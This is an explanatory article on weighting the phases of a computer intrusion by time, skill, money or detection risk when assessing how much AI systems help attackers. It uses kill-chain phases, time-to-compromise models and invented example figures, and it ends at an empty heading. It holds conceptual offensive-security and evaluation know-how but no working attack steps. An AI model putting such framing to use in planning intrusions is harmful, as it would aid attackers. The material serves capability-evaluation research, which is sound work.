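# Time, skill, money or detection risk: choosing the cost by which to weight the phases of an intrusion

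## Weighting the phases of an intrusion by cost

Cost weighting is a method for deciding how much each phase of a computer intrusion should count when assessing how much an AI system would help an attacker. An intrusion is an entire attack on a network, from choosing a target to stealing data or shutting down machines. Some phases take an attacker an afternoon and others take months, so counting them equally treats help with a short phase as if it were as valuable as help with a long one. Some assessors therefore give the most weight to the phases that cost attackers most. Cost can mean time, scarce expertise, money or the risk of discovery, and the order of the phases changes depending on which meaning is used.

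### The seven phases

A popular way to divide an intrusion comes from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and fitted it to the well-funded groups that attack the same organisations for years on end. Their chain has seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches possible targets and picks one.
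2. Weaponization: the attacker combines malicious software with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) into something fit to send.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets that package to the target.
4. Exploitation: the package sets off the attacker's code, through a flaw in the software or by fooling a user.
5. Installation: the attacker's software settles on the machine, so that access lasts.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to a server outside, and the attacker can now work inside the network by hand.
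7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the whole effort was for, which is usually copying data out and sometimes damaging it or moving on to other machines.

The phases form a chain because a failure at any one of them stops everything after it. Hutchins and his colleagues, writing for defenders, argued that if defenders adapt faster than attackers, each new attempt costs the attacker more. This holds whether cost is measured in time, skill, money or detection risk, but an assessor who wants numbers has to choose one.

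Dividing an intrusion into seven phases is a convention. In *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) note variants with as many as eighteen stages and repeat a common criticism of the original chain, that it focuses too much on malware and the network's outer edge. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, has fourteen steps in the version that Hamin and Scott (2024) condense into five in *Hacking with AI*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, also use ATT&CK to sort real cases of AI misuse in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. The older chain is still in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a version of it.

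### Why assessors weight at all

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a capability assessment as a procedure for finding out whether one of the most advanced AI models has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. It describes the practice of the Forum's member companies, which mostly run evaluations (structured tests) and interpret the results. In one common kind, the bottleneck assessment, experts identify the obstacles that keep people from causing severe harm, and the assessor tests whether the model removes them. Weighting the phases of an intrusion by cost is one way to identify those obstacles.

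Another approach is to simulate a long stretch of the attack from end to end and see how far the model gets. Nobody has to guess beforehand which phase is the obstacle, but the simulation takes a lot of compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute used a simulated network attack of 32 steps. They gave each model five attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or as much as half a billion tokens on a single scenario.

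Cutting the token budget to save money is also risky, because a low score may then only mean that the model ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity, and that a fixed budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. An assessor with limited money is probably better off testing a few phases properly than all of them badly, and then has to choose which phases to test.

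Assessors have to choose among phases because their budgets are limited, but favoring the costly phases needs a separate reason. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives one in its cost collapse argument. Complex attacks have needed time, expertise, tools and infrastructure, which has limited them to attackers with plenty of resources. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take months of expert research. If an AI system does part of that research, people who previously lacked the resources for the attack can now attempt it. A phase that never needed many resources kept few people out, so reducing what it needs enables few new attackers.

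The argument applies best to attackers whom cost has kept out. It applies less well to criminals who already run low-cost attacks in bulk, because someone who repeats a five-minute job ten thousand times benefits from a tool that does it in one minute. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing "capability uplift", which brings sophisticated attacks within reach of more people, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Hamin and Scott similarly distinguish help that lets novices take part from help that makes experts better. Cost weights for a single intrusion capture capability uplift better than throughput uplift.

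Weights can be based on prevalence instead of cost. Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and their benchmark includes weights for particular techniques based on how often attackers use them. Prevalence is a good guide to what attackers do now, but a poor one to attacks that are rare because they cost too much, which are the attacks the cost collapse argument is about.

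### The formula

The weight of a phase is its cost divided by the cost of all the phases together. With $n$ phases, and $c_i$ for the cost of phase $i$:

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

The weights add up to one, so they can be written as percentages. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the percentage for each phase of thirteen historical attacks, using estimates from ten of Google's offensive security experts.

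A phase's weight is the largest share of the total cost that help with that phase alone could remove. If a phase accounts for 5% of an attacker's working days, a tool that did the whole phase without taking any of the attacker's time would save only 5% of those days.

A phase that makes up 5% of an attack's cost is not necessarily 5% as important as the whole attack, because the attacker still has to get through it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates another way to combine phases, which is to estimate the attacker's chance of success at each one and multiply the chances together. Raising the chance of success at any phase by a tenth of its value then raises the chance for the whole attack by the same proportion, whatever the phase costs. A low-cost phase that usually fails can therefore matter a great deal under this method and hardly at all when phases are weighted by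 cost.

Multiplying also has its problems. For one type of attack, multiplying the chances that paper gives for each phase yields 0.084. Its other estimate of the same quantity, based on tests over a full simulated network, is 0.60 for a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in restricted form in April 2026. The paper leaves this roughly sevenfold discrepancy as an open question. Numbers for separate phases therefore do not reliably add or multiply up to the behaviour of the whole intrusion, and an assessor who uses cost weights should expect some of the same problems.

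### Four costs

The formula works only after somebody has decided what $c$ stands for. Researchers who draw attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller steps, met this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, point out that asking for "the costs" of a scenario is not yet a proper question. The asker has to say whose costs, and whether they want the lowest, the highest or the average. The kind of cost needs settling too, and their survey of the literature lists the attacker's costs, time, special skill and the detectability of the attack as separate attributes. Four kinds matter here:

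- Time is either labour time, the days of human work that a phase takes, or elapsed time, the days on the calendar from its start to its end, waiting included.
- Skill means the skill threshold, the lowest level of expertise at which a person or team can complete the phase at all.
- Money means cash outlay, what the attacker actually pays for tools, access, infrastructure or computing.
- Detection risk is the chance that the defender discovers the phase, together with what discovery would cost the attacker.

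An attack, or a single phase of one, can be low on one of these costs and high on another. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) gives the example of an attack that saves money but takes longer or needs a better-trained person.

### An invented intrusion

Figures for every phase of a real intrusion are hard to find. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the record of past operations as scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and intelligence products that describe operations in different ways. It proposes a consistent dataset and an analysis of which missing capabilities hold attackers back. Haga, Meland and Sindre dealt with the shortage by asking for a range of costs and a level of confidence instead of a single number.

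The intrusion below and all its figures are invented, solely to show the arithmetic. It has four phases instead of the kill chain's seven because it puts delivery and exploitation in one row and groups installation, command and control, and actions on objectives as "actions inside the network".

| Phase (invented figures) | Labour time | Elapsed time | Skill threshold | Cash outlay | Chance of discovery |
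|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 20 days | 20 days | Proficient | $1,000 | 1% |
| Weaponization | 40 days | 40 days | Expert | $30,000 | 0% |
| Delivery and exploitation | 5 days | 30 days | Proficient | $4,000 | 10% |
| Actions inside the network | 35 days | 60 days | Proficient | $5,000 | 30% |
| Total | 100 days | 150 days | | $40,000 | |

The phases follow one another, so their calendar days add up to 150. The attacker works on 100 of those days and waits on the other 50, 25 during delivery and exploitation and 25 inside the network. Weaponization has no chance of discovery because it happens on the attacker's own machines, which the defender cannot see.

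Dividing each figure by its column's total gives the weights:

| Phase (invented figures) | Share of labour time | Share of elapsed time | Share of cash outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Weaponization | 40% | 27% | 75% |
| Delivery and exploitation | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Actions inside the network | 35% | 40% | 12.5% |

The second table omits two columns from the first, skill and detection risk. Skill has no percentages because "expert" and "proficient" are levels, which can be ranked but not expressed as fractions of a total. *ADTool* (2013), on a program for analysing attack trees, likewise treats time, cost and probability as real numbers and required skill as a level. Shares of detection risk can be calculated, but not by division alone, because the probabilities do not simply add and the calculation must also include the consequences of discovery. The order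 of the phases by detection risk is clear enough without shares.

Weaponization takes the most labour time, cash and skill. It is the only phase that needs an expert, and it has the lowest detection risk. Actions inside the network take the most elapsed time and have the highest detection risk, but they use only an eighth of the cash.

Suppose an assessor has forty test runs to divide among the phases in proportion to their weights. If the weights are based on labour time, weaponization gets 16 runs, actions inside the network get 14 and reconnaissance gets 8. If they are based on cash, weaponization gets 30, actions inside the network get 5 and reconnaissance gets 1, even though the intrusion and the AI system are the same.

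The findings shift in the same way. A free AI tool that instantly did all the weaponization and nothing else would save the attacker 75% of the cash, 40% of the labour and 27% of the calendar time, and would remove the only need for an expert. It would not change the chance of getting caught. The tool would therefore greatly help an attacker short of money or skill, but do almost nothing for one who has plenty of both and mainly fears discovery.

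The weights also go out of date as AI improves. If a tool halves the labour of weaponization, from 40 days to 20, the total falls to 80 days and the labour shares become 25%, 25%, 6% and 44%. Actions inside the network now have the largest share of labour as well. The assessor therefore has to say whether the baseline for the weights is an attacker with no AI or one with last year's AI. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method with measuring inflation, where statisticians follow the price of a basket of goods, and they intend to keep the basket up to date.

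The ranking also depends on how the intrusion is divided into phases, so two assessments that agree on every estimate of time and money can still rank the phases differently. Actions inside the network lead on elapsed time partly because that row combines three phases of the kill chain. If its 60 days were split evenly into three rows of 20, each would account for 13% of the total, and weaponization, at 27%, would lead on elapsed time too. Rodriguez and colleagues combine delivery with exploitation in their table of observed AI misuse but separate them in their cost estimates, and either choice is reasonable.

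## Time: elapsed days, working hours and machine hours

A phase's duration can mean at least three things: elapsed time (days on the calendar), labour time (days of human work) or machine time (how long computers run). Labour time is added up over people and machine time over computers, so two people who work for three days put in six days of labour. A program left running overnight uses a night of elapsed time and a night of machine time, but almost no labour.

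In the invented intrusion, weaponization takes the most labour, but the 50 days of waiting put actions inside the network ahead of it in elapsed time. The share for delivery and exploitation changes most, from 5% of the labour to 20% of the elapsed time. That phase therefore takes longer than reconnaissance, which requires four times as much labour.

### Waiting that the attacker cannot hurry

An attacker who has sent a message has to wait for somebody to open it, and one already inside a network may have to wait for an administrator to log in. How long they wait depends on other people's habits, which the attacker can do little about.

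Adding staff shortens only the work. Suppose the labour of a phase divides perfectly among $k$ people. If $L_i$ is the labour in phase $i$ and $W_i$ the waiting, the elapsed time is

$$E_i = \frac{L_i}{k} + W_i$$

| Elapsed days (invented figures) | One person | Two people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Weaponization | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Delivery and exploitation | 30 | 27.5 | 25 |
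| Actions inside the network | 60 | 42.5 | 25 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 50 |

AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) go in the same place in the formula as people. Adding more of them does not shorten the 50 days of waiting. Real teams take longer than the table shows, because work rarely divides perfectly.

In the table, elapsed-time weights also depend on team size. Delivery and exploitation takes 20% of the elapsed time with one person, 27.5% with two and 50% with an unlimited number, but always 5% of the labour. An assessor who weights by elapsed time therefore has to specify the size of the attacking team.

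Waiting also matters more to some attackers than to others. A criminal group with hundreds of possible targets can work on the rest while one of them is slow to respond, so labour time is probably a better measure for it than elapsed time. Days spent waiting do matter to an attacker with a deadline, or one whose way in will close when the defender installs an update.

### Time-to-compromise models

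Security researchers tried to measure attacks in days long before anyone needed to weight phases for AI. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory made the best-known attempt in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005). They wanted to know how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to an industrial control system.

Their time-to-compromise is the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of access to one component of a system. The attacker can be in one of three situations:

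- A known flaw exists, and the attacker already has an exploit for it. This takes $t_1$, which they set at one day.
- A known flaw exists, but the attacker has to find or write the exploit. This takes $t_2$, which is 5.8 days for each flaw the attacker has to try.
- No known flaw is usable, and the attacker has to wait for a new one or look for it. This takes $t_3$, which is 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice.

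The expected time is an average of the three, weighted by how likely each situation is:

$$T = t_1P_1 + t_2(1-P_1)(1-u) + t_3\,u(1-P_1)$$

Here $P_1$ is the chance that the attacker has a suitable exploit ready, and $u$ is the chance that the attacker lacks the skill to use any of the known flaws. In their case study, the weakest component had 19 known flaws. An expert has roughly a 60% chance of having an exploit ready, and $u$ is zero because an expert can use any flaw. The expected time is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

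McQueen and colleagues combine different kinds of days. The one day in $t_1$ is eight hours of labour. The 5.8 days are calendar time, the average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code for it. The average gap between discoveries of new flaws, which they put at 30.42 days (a twelfth of a year), is also calendar time. They call the total a measure of effort, assuming that the attacker spends effort uniformly. If the attacker worked at a constant rate, labour and calendar days would rise together and mixing them would do little harm. But an attacker who is waiting for somebody else to find a flaw isn't working at a constant rate.

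McQueen and colleagues say they have not validated the estimates. A later revision, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* presents another model, which divides the target into zones and represents the attacker's possible routes with a method biologists use for predators. The model produces intervals instead of a single expected time, which seems wise given how little data there is.

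### What happened when researchers timed attackers

The eight hours in $t_1$ come from experiments with students. McQueen and colleagues knew that teams of two had needed about four hours on average for a successful attack. They could not tell whether this meant four hours for the team or four for each member, so they chose eight, "somewhat arbitrarily". The distinction between labour and elapsed time had been lost between one paper and the next, and the number doubled as a result.

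The experiments began at Chalmers University in Gothenburg with a pilot that Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. Thirteen attackers, most of them regular students there, spent seven weeks trying to break into a system of 22 workstations that other people were using for ordinary work. They had permission and a list of rules, and they reported what they did and how long it took. The organisers had hoped each attacker would do three to five days of effective work, spread over two to four weeks.

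The reports were meant to record working time, software running time and calendar time separately, but some attackers left out planning and reported only their time at the machine. Several worked on more than one attack at once and could not say how many hours each took. Others forgot to give units or dates. The system automatically logged more than 73,000 of their commands, but it was hard to recover the missing times from the log, and the attackers had done some of the work on other computers. Experts asked how many days a phase took them will probably make some of the same errors, and are more likely to underestimate than overestimate.

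Olovsson and colleagues also found that some attacks, which they called "dormant", had no effect after the attacker set them up until another user did something. They concluded that working time alone could not describe such an attack, and that a measure might have to include how busy the system normally was.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. These phases describe how an attacker's work develops over weeks and do not correspond to the steps of the kill chain. Breaches are unlikely in the learning phase, much more likely in the standard phase, and unlikely again in the innovative phase, when standard methods have run out and the attacker has to invent new ones. *Security intrusion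 process* (1997) presents the same hypothesis, from an experiment in which the organisers continuously recorded students' activities.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long the attacker had already been trying. Times with this distribution vary a lot. If the mean were four hours, half of the breaches would come within 2.8 hours of the previous one, and about one in seven would take more than eight.

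The choice between mean and median durations matters for weights because the mean durations of the phases add up to the mean duration of the whole intrusion, whatever their distributions, while medians generally don't add up this way. An expert who gives the "typical" time for a phase may well be giving something closer to the median, and then phases with very variable durations get too little weight.

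The measured time also depends on when the clock starts. According to the trade publication TechTarget, a breach study by the telecoms company Verizon found that attackers usually got from their first action to their first compromised machine in seconds or minutes, but a critic named Pogue pointed out that the study left out intelligence gathering and other preparation. In the invented intrusion, 60 of the 100 days of labour come before delivery. If the clock started at delivery, only 40 days would remain, and the share of actions inside the network would rise from 35% to 88%. Defenders' records probably leave out preparation too, since defenders see little of what happens on the attacker's own machines.

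### The time horizon

A popular measure of AI ability, the 50% time horizon, uses time in another sense. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to complete the tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

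"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" first timed people with relevant expertise on research engineering problems from RE-Bench, software tasks from HCAST, and 66 shorter tasks written for the study. It then ran AI systems on the tasks and fitted a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

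This procedure times only the people. Kwa and colleagues give a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, which means that o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people about 110 minutes. The human time measures how difficult the task is, not how long the system runs, so o3 itself might have finished in five minutes or in five hours.

A horizon is therefore easier to compare with labour time than with elapsed time, but it still can't be compared directly with the length of a phase. Forty days of labour on weaponization might consist of eighty separate half-day jobs or one long problem in which every step depends on the last. A system with a half-day horizon could make real progress on the eighty jobs but would probably fail at the single problem.

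### Time depends on who is working

Hours of labour also assume a level of skill, even when it isn't stated. For the component with 19 known flaws, McQueen and colleagues estimated 2.9 days for an expert, 6.5 for an intermediate attacker, 13.2 for a beginner and 55.5 for a novice. The novice takes nineteen times as long as the expert on the same phase. The relative weights of the phases would stay the same if that ratio held for every phase, but there is no reason to expect that. Even within the model, the ratio falls to about nine for a component with no known flaws.

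A phase has no meaningful duration in days for a person who could never complete it. McQueen and colleagues avoid this problem by converting missing skill into waiting time. Their novice can use only 15% of flaws, so must wait more than six months on average for an easy one. That might be reasonable for a patient attacker who will take any way in. It's less convincing for a phase that needs an expert however long the attacker waits, such as weaponization in the invented intrusion.

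More skill doesn't always mean less time, either. *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency* (2024), a study of IT students trying to hack a website, cites an earlier finding that financially motivated hackers can be fast and unsophisticated or slow and sophisticated. This need not contradict McQueen and colleagues, who compare people of different skill on the same component, because sophisticated attackers may choose harder targets or take more care. A long phase in a real case is therefore weak evidence about how skilled the attacker was.

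Learning makes a phase's hours even harder to count. One of the Chalmers students knew that a certain method existed but had to look it up in manuals, and spent much more time on it than most of the others who used it. Those extra hours are part of the phase on a first attempt but would nearly disappear by the tenth, so an assessor has to decide whether the imagined attacker is a beginner or has done this before. The same issue applies to the time horizon, which is based on the hours of people who already had the relevant expertise.

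### A hundred agents for an hour

Suppose a hundred AI agents work in parallel for one hour, and a person spends fifteen minutes starting them and reading the results. The elapsed time is an hour and a quarter, the human labour is fifteen minutes, and the machine time is a hundred agent-hours.

If the 100 agents each finished a different job that would take an expert eight hours, they replaced 800 hours of skilled labour, or 100 working days. If they all tried the same job, they replaced at most eight hours, even if every one succeeded.

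Trying the same job a hundred times can still be worthwhile. If each agent has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Copies of the same model probably tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. Even so, a hundred attempts may be enough to complete a job well beyond a system's 50% horizon, which describes single attempts.

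Using agents doesn't change the weights as long as the baseline is an attacker without AI, because that attacker still needs 40 days of human labour. The agents do change the saving, which an assessor should report separately in labour and in elapsed time. The hundred agents might remove all the labour from delivery and exploitation and still leave 25 of that phase's 30 calendar days.

The problem is older than AI agents. One program in the Chalmers pilot ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations at once, which took one day of elapsed time, 528 machine hours and little working time. Olovsson and colleagues thought the extra machines had to be counted, but found no clear way to combine them with working time. Since an attacker can rent machines, it may be easier to treat machine hours as money.

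### The case for time

Time has a true zero, so 40 days are twice as long as 20. The weight formula needs this property because it divides the cost of one phase by the total for all the phases. Time can also be measured with clocks and logs, even when people's memories are poor. It has the same unit in every phase, so an assessor can compare reconnaissance with weaponization directly, although a day of an expert's work is harder to get than a day of anyone else's.

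Engineers measure reliability as a rate of failure over time. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a similar measure for security, but decided that for deliberate attacks time "will rarely be an appropriate variable". They proposed effort instead, which would include money, elapsed time, experience and ability. One of their examples is a bribe, which takes only a moment to offer and whose chance of success depends on its size. A time-weighted assessment would give almost no weight to a phase that the attacker gets through with a bribe, even if the whole intrusion depends on it.

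The example is a good one, but much of the rest of the argument concerns time as the system's owner experiences it, which passes even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and colleagues allow that effort could sometimes be the attacker's own time. Effort also proved hard to measure. The Chalmers pilot was partly an attempt to build a single measure of it, but the organisers ended up unsure how to quantify its components, let alone combine them. When McQueen and colleagues needed a figure twelve years later, they went back to measuring time in days.

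Labour time at a stated level of expertise is probably the best of the three measures for phases that are mostly skilled work. It works badly for phases that an attacker can pay to get through, and it leaves out the 25 days spent waiting for somebody to open a message.

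## Skill: the expertise a phase demands

In the invented intrusion, weaponization takes an expert 40 days. An attacker can't replace that expert with someone less skilled working for 400 days, because each phase needs a minimum level of skill, and people below it fail however long they work.

An attacker uses up time and money, but an expert who finishes one phase is just as skilled at the start of the next. The expert's working days are limited, but they already count as labour time. Skill also doesn't add up across people, since ten laymen together don't have the skill of one expert.

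It doesn't add up across phases either. The skill that a whole intrusion demands is the highest threshold among its phases. If $s_i$ is the threshold of phase $i$, the threshold for the whole is

$$S = \max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$$

In the invented intrusion, weaponization needs an expert and the other phases need someone proficient, so $S$ is "expert". A tool that let a layman do the reconnaissance would not change $S$, but one that let a proficient person do the weaponization would lower $S$ to "proficient", and anyone at that level could then carry out the attack. If two phases needed an expert, a tool for only one of them would not let anyone new carry out the attack, even though it would still be assigned a share of the saving under weights based on labour.

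A sharp skill threshold is a simplification, because repeated attempts can help people just as they help AI agents. If ten laymen each have an independent 5% chance, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, which may be good enough for a patient group. A usable threshold therefore needs a success rate and a time limit, such as the lowest skill level at which half of all attempts succeed within a month. The novice in McQueen and colleagues' model takes 55.5 days on average to compromise one component, and so would probably meet that success rate if the limit were a year but not if it were a week.

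### Technique, target and organisation

Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, studies why states struggle to build hacking units. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, lists five things such a unit needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. He puts people first, and he means linguists, strategists, lawyers and specialists in the target as well as programmers. Their expertise falls into roughly three kinds:

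- General technical skill includes writing and testing software, finding flaws and running computer systems. Most of it carries over from one target to the next.
- Knowledge of the target covers how one particular network works, along with whatever that network controls. Much of it is useless anywhere else.
- Organisational skill means planning the operation, coordinating the people in it and judging what to do next.

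Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, required a great deal of knowledge about its target and some expertise outside computing. Smeets explains in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, that the United States and Israel, the countries widely held responsible, mapped the site and rebuilt part of it to test their code, which required nuclear scientists. They also had help from a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic.

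Target knowledge can partly replace technical skill. Smeets argues that attackers who know their target well often need only publicly known flaws, which are much easier to exploit than unknown ones. The skill thresholds of different phases therefore depend on one another. Longer reconnaissance may lower the skill that weaponization requires, and an assessor who asks experts about each phase separately will probably miss this dependence.

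Organisational skill matters most when the attacker needs a particular result at a particular time. Smeets uses the analogy of stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a car parked on a dark street, but taking the bag from one specified car while it is moving, at two in the afternoon, requires planning and a team. He thinks one hacking course is enough for an untargeted attack whose timing and effect don't matter much. The skill threshold for a phase therefore depends on the attacker's objective. Some organisational demands also depend on the type of attacker, since a state that operates under law needs lawyers and a criminal gang doesn't.

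An intruder's judgment is hard to see from the outside. Smeets expects the best agencies to use the simplest technique that will work and save their advanced ones for when they need them. An investigator who grades an intrusion by its most sophisticated code would underrate such an agency.

### Measuring expertise

Assessors measure skill in four main ways, and each leaves something out.

**Named levels.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically need more than ten. Years of experience are easy to understand but measure exposure better than ability. Smeets points out that hackers lose skills they don't practise, and that some of the best learned by playing around as children, which no formal record of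 experience would show.

Skill levels also give only a ranking (an ordinal scale), so the labels don't show whether the step from apprentice to practitioner is bigger than the step from practitioner to expert. Some schemes, such as the Common Criteria (an international standard for evaluating security products), assign points to each level, but those points are set by convention.

Other scales classify operations instead of people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses one with five levels, from OC1 for amateur attempts to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It assigns each attacker the highest level of operation that the attacker would carry out. But the levels reflect priority as well as skill, so a state's best team might spend most of the year on OC3 work.

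Skill can be measured by **the share of practitioners who can do the task**. A share is a real number, so a task that 2% of practitioners can do is meaningfully rarer than one that 20% can do. But the share depends on how long people get to try and on who counts as a practitioner, which is hard to decide. When Rodriguez and colleagues asked Google's security experts to estimate the cost of past attacks, they told them to imagine a Google expert of median skill. That person is presumably well above the median of the profession, and further still above the median criminal.

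A high salary suggests that a job is in demand and that few people can do it, but using one salary for every phase can hide differences in skill between them. Rodriguez and colleagues converted every estimated day of work into money at $500,000 a year. This prices a median expert's labour consistently, but it makes a day of routine setup cost as much as a day of finding unknown flaws. Skill therefore affects their weights only where harder work takes the median expert more days.

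Their experts also estimated the least work each phase would take a sophisticated attacker. Comparing the two estimates for each phase would show where extra skill saves the most work, but they publish only one average per phase.

**Difficulty tiers in contests.** In a capture-the-flag challenge, solvers break into a test system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 such challenges, which experts sorted into four difficulty tiers using their own judgment and comparisons with public tasks. Practitioners with limited experience can solve the easy challenges, while the hard ones are difficult even for experienced people.

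The tiers describe difficulty for people, and AI systems may find different things difficult. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved half of the easy challenges, 14% of the medium ones and 8% of the hard ones, roughly in line with the tiers. But its results also varied a lot by subject, with success in 40% of its attempts at staying hidden and similar tasks and in about 6% of its attempts at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this is because staying hidden requires fewer long sequences of perfect syntax, a difference that would matter little to a person who knows the syntax by heart.

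Contest organisers can also rank tasks by how quickly people solve them. Murray and colleagues rank the 40 tasks in a benchmark called Cybench by first solve time, the time taken by the fastest human team. They admit this measure is noisy, because a tedious task can take a long time without requiring much skill and the fastest team is not typical. The measure infers skill from time, so it cannot show whether time and skill rank the phases of an intrusion differently.

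They can certainly differ for a single task. AISI reported that by mid-2025 the best models had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert a little over an hour. In the same year it tested the first model to complete some tasks that typically call for ten years of experience. An expert may need a decade to learn how to do an hour's work. (The hour is out of date. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an estimate from February 2026 had the length doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models beat even that trend.)

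Contests mostly test general technical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, so it needed little knowledge of the target and didn't have to choose what to attack. Solvers also know that a solution exists, which real attackers often don't know.

### Why scarce skill is hard to price

The cost of training gives one rough price for skill. *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that interactive on-net operators, whose role US Cyber Command considers critical, take between one and nearly three years to train and certify. Military officials put the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 a person. GAO could not make its own estimate because the cost varied with the contract and the number of students.

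Even an exact training bill wouldn't give the cost of skill in one intrusion, because the operator can use the same skill again. The Navy and the Air Force require three years of service after the training. Spread over three years, $500,000 comes to about $167,000 a year. GAO estimated that the Army's general rules would require an officer to serve about 1.88 years, which would raise the figure to about $266,000 a year. Some Army officers have left soon after finishing a year-long course. The share of the bill for one phase of one attack depends on how many other attacks the operator works on, which an assessor rarely knows.

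Paying more also does little to speed up the supply of experts. A group that needs an expert this month can try to hire one, but it can't train one in time. Smeets says that some countries believed in six-week courses while others concluded that operators need at least a year, and that nobody has found it easy to write a curriculum. In 2021, four of the Marine Corps' six cyber career fields had less than 80% of their authorised staff, and private companies compete for the same people.

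Total headcount is a poor guide to the supply of skilled people. GAO (2025) counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in almost 440 US defence organisations that conduct cyberspace operations, but their work includes attack, defence and running the department's own networks. The number who could do the weaponization for a difficult target is much smaller and has not been published.

Criminals also can't advertise openly, and a recruit may be a police informer. A specialist with a good legal job would want a lot of money to take the risk, and some would refuse any offer, so a legal salary is probably closer to the minimum criminals would have to pay than to the average. Criminal groups can still recruit. Conti, which extorted money by locking victims' files, kept staff on a payroll and reportedly had a human resources department. Smeets told Hear This Idea that other groups hand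 their operations to outside affiliates, which makes the operations easier to scale and harder to control.

### When a tool does the expert's work

Suppose an expert spends months building a tool, and a novice then uses it to complete a phase that used to need an expert. Whether the phase now demands less skill depends on whose skill the assessor measures. The maker needed expertise to build the tool, but copying it requires none. When the question is who can carry out the attack, the user's skill is what matters, and the user now needs less. An assessor who counted the maker's expertise for every user would conclude that the phase still needs an expert and would overlook every novice who has the tool.

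The usual examples are less clear than the thought experiment. The malware WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, both used code leaked from US intelligence. Smeets agrees that they would probably have done less damage without the leak. But he attributes WannaCry to North Korean state hackers and NotPetya to a Russian military unit, so the code helped people who were already skilled. WannaCry also earned very little money, partly because its makers developed it badly. The leaked code helped with only some phases, and the skill thresholds of the others still applied.

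Even within its own phase, a tool may replace less skill than it appears to. The security specialist Dan Geer, whom Smeets quotes, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter in the target, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw. A novice can run the tool but may not know what to do when it fails. The tool may also lower the skill required only temporarily, because defenders update their systems and a well-known trick stops working. Unlike the expert who invented the trick, a novice then has to wait for somebody to supply another.

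An assessor can test for this difference by letting a novice succeed with a tool or an AI system, then changing the test environment so that the same solution no longer works. If the novice can still finish, the threshold has fallen for more than that one solution. As a related measure, Rodriguez and colleagues propose inferring the skill that a phase still requires from the expertise a user needs to get help from the AI system, including how complex the prompts have to be.

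### Capability uplift and throughput uplift

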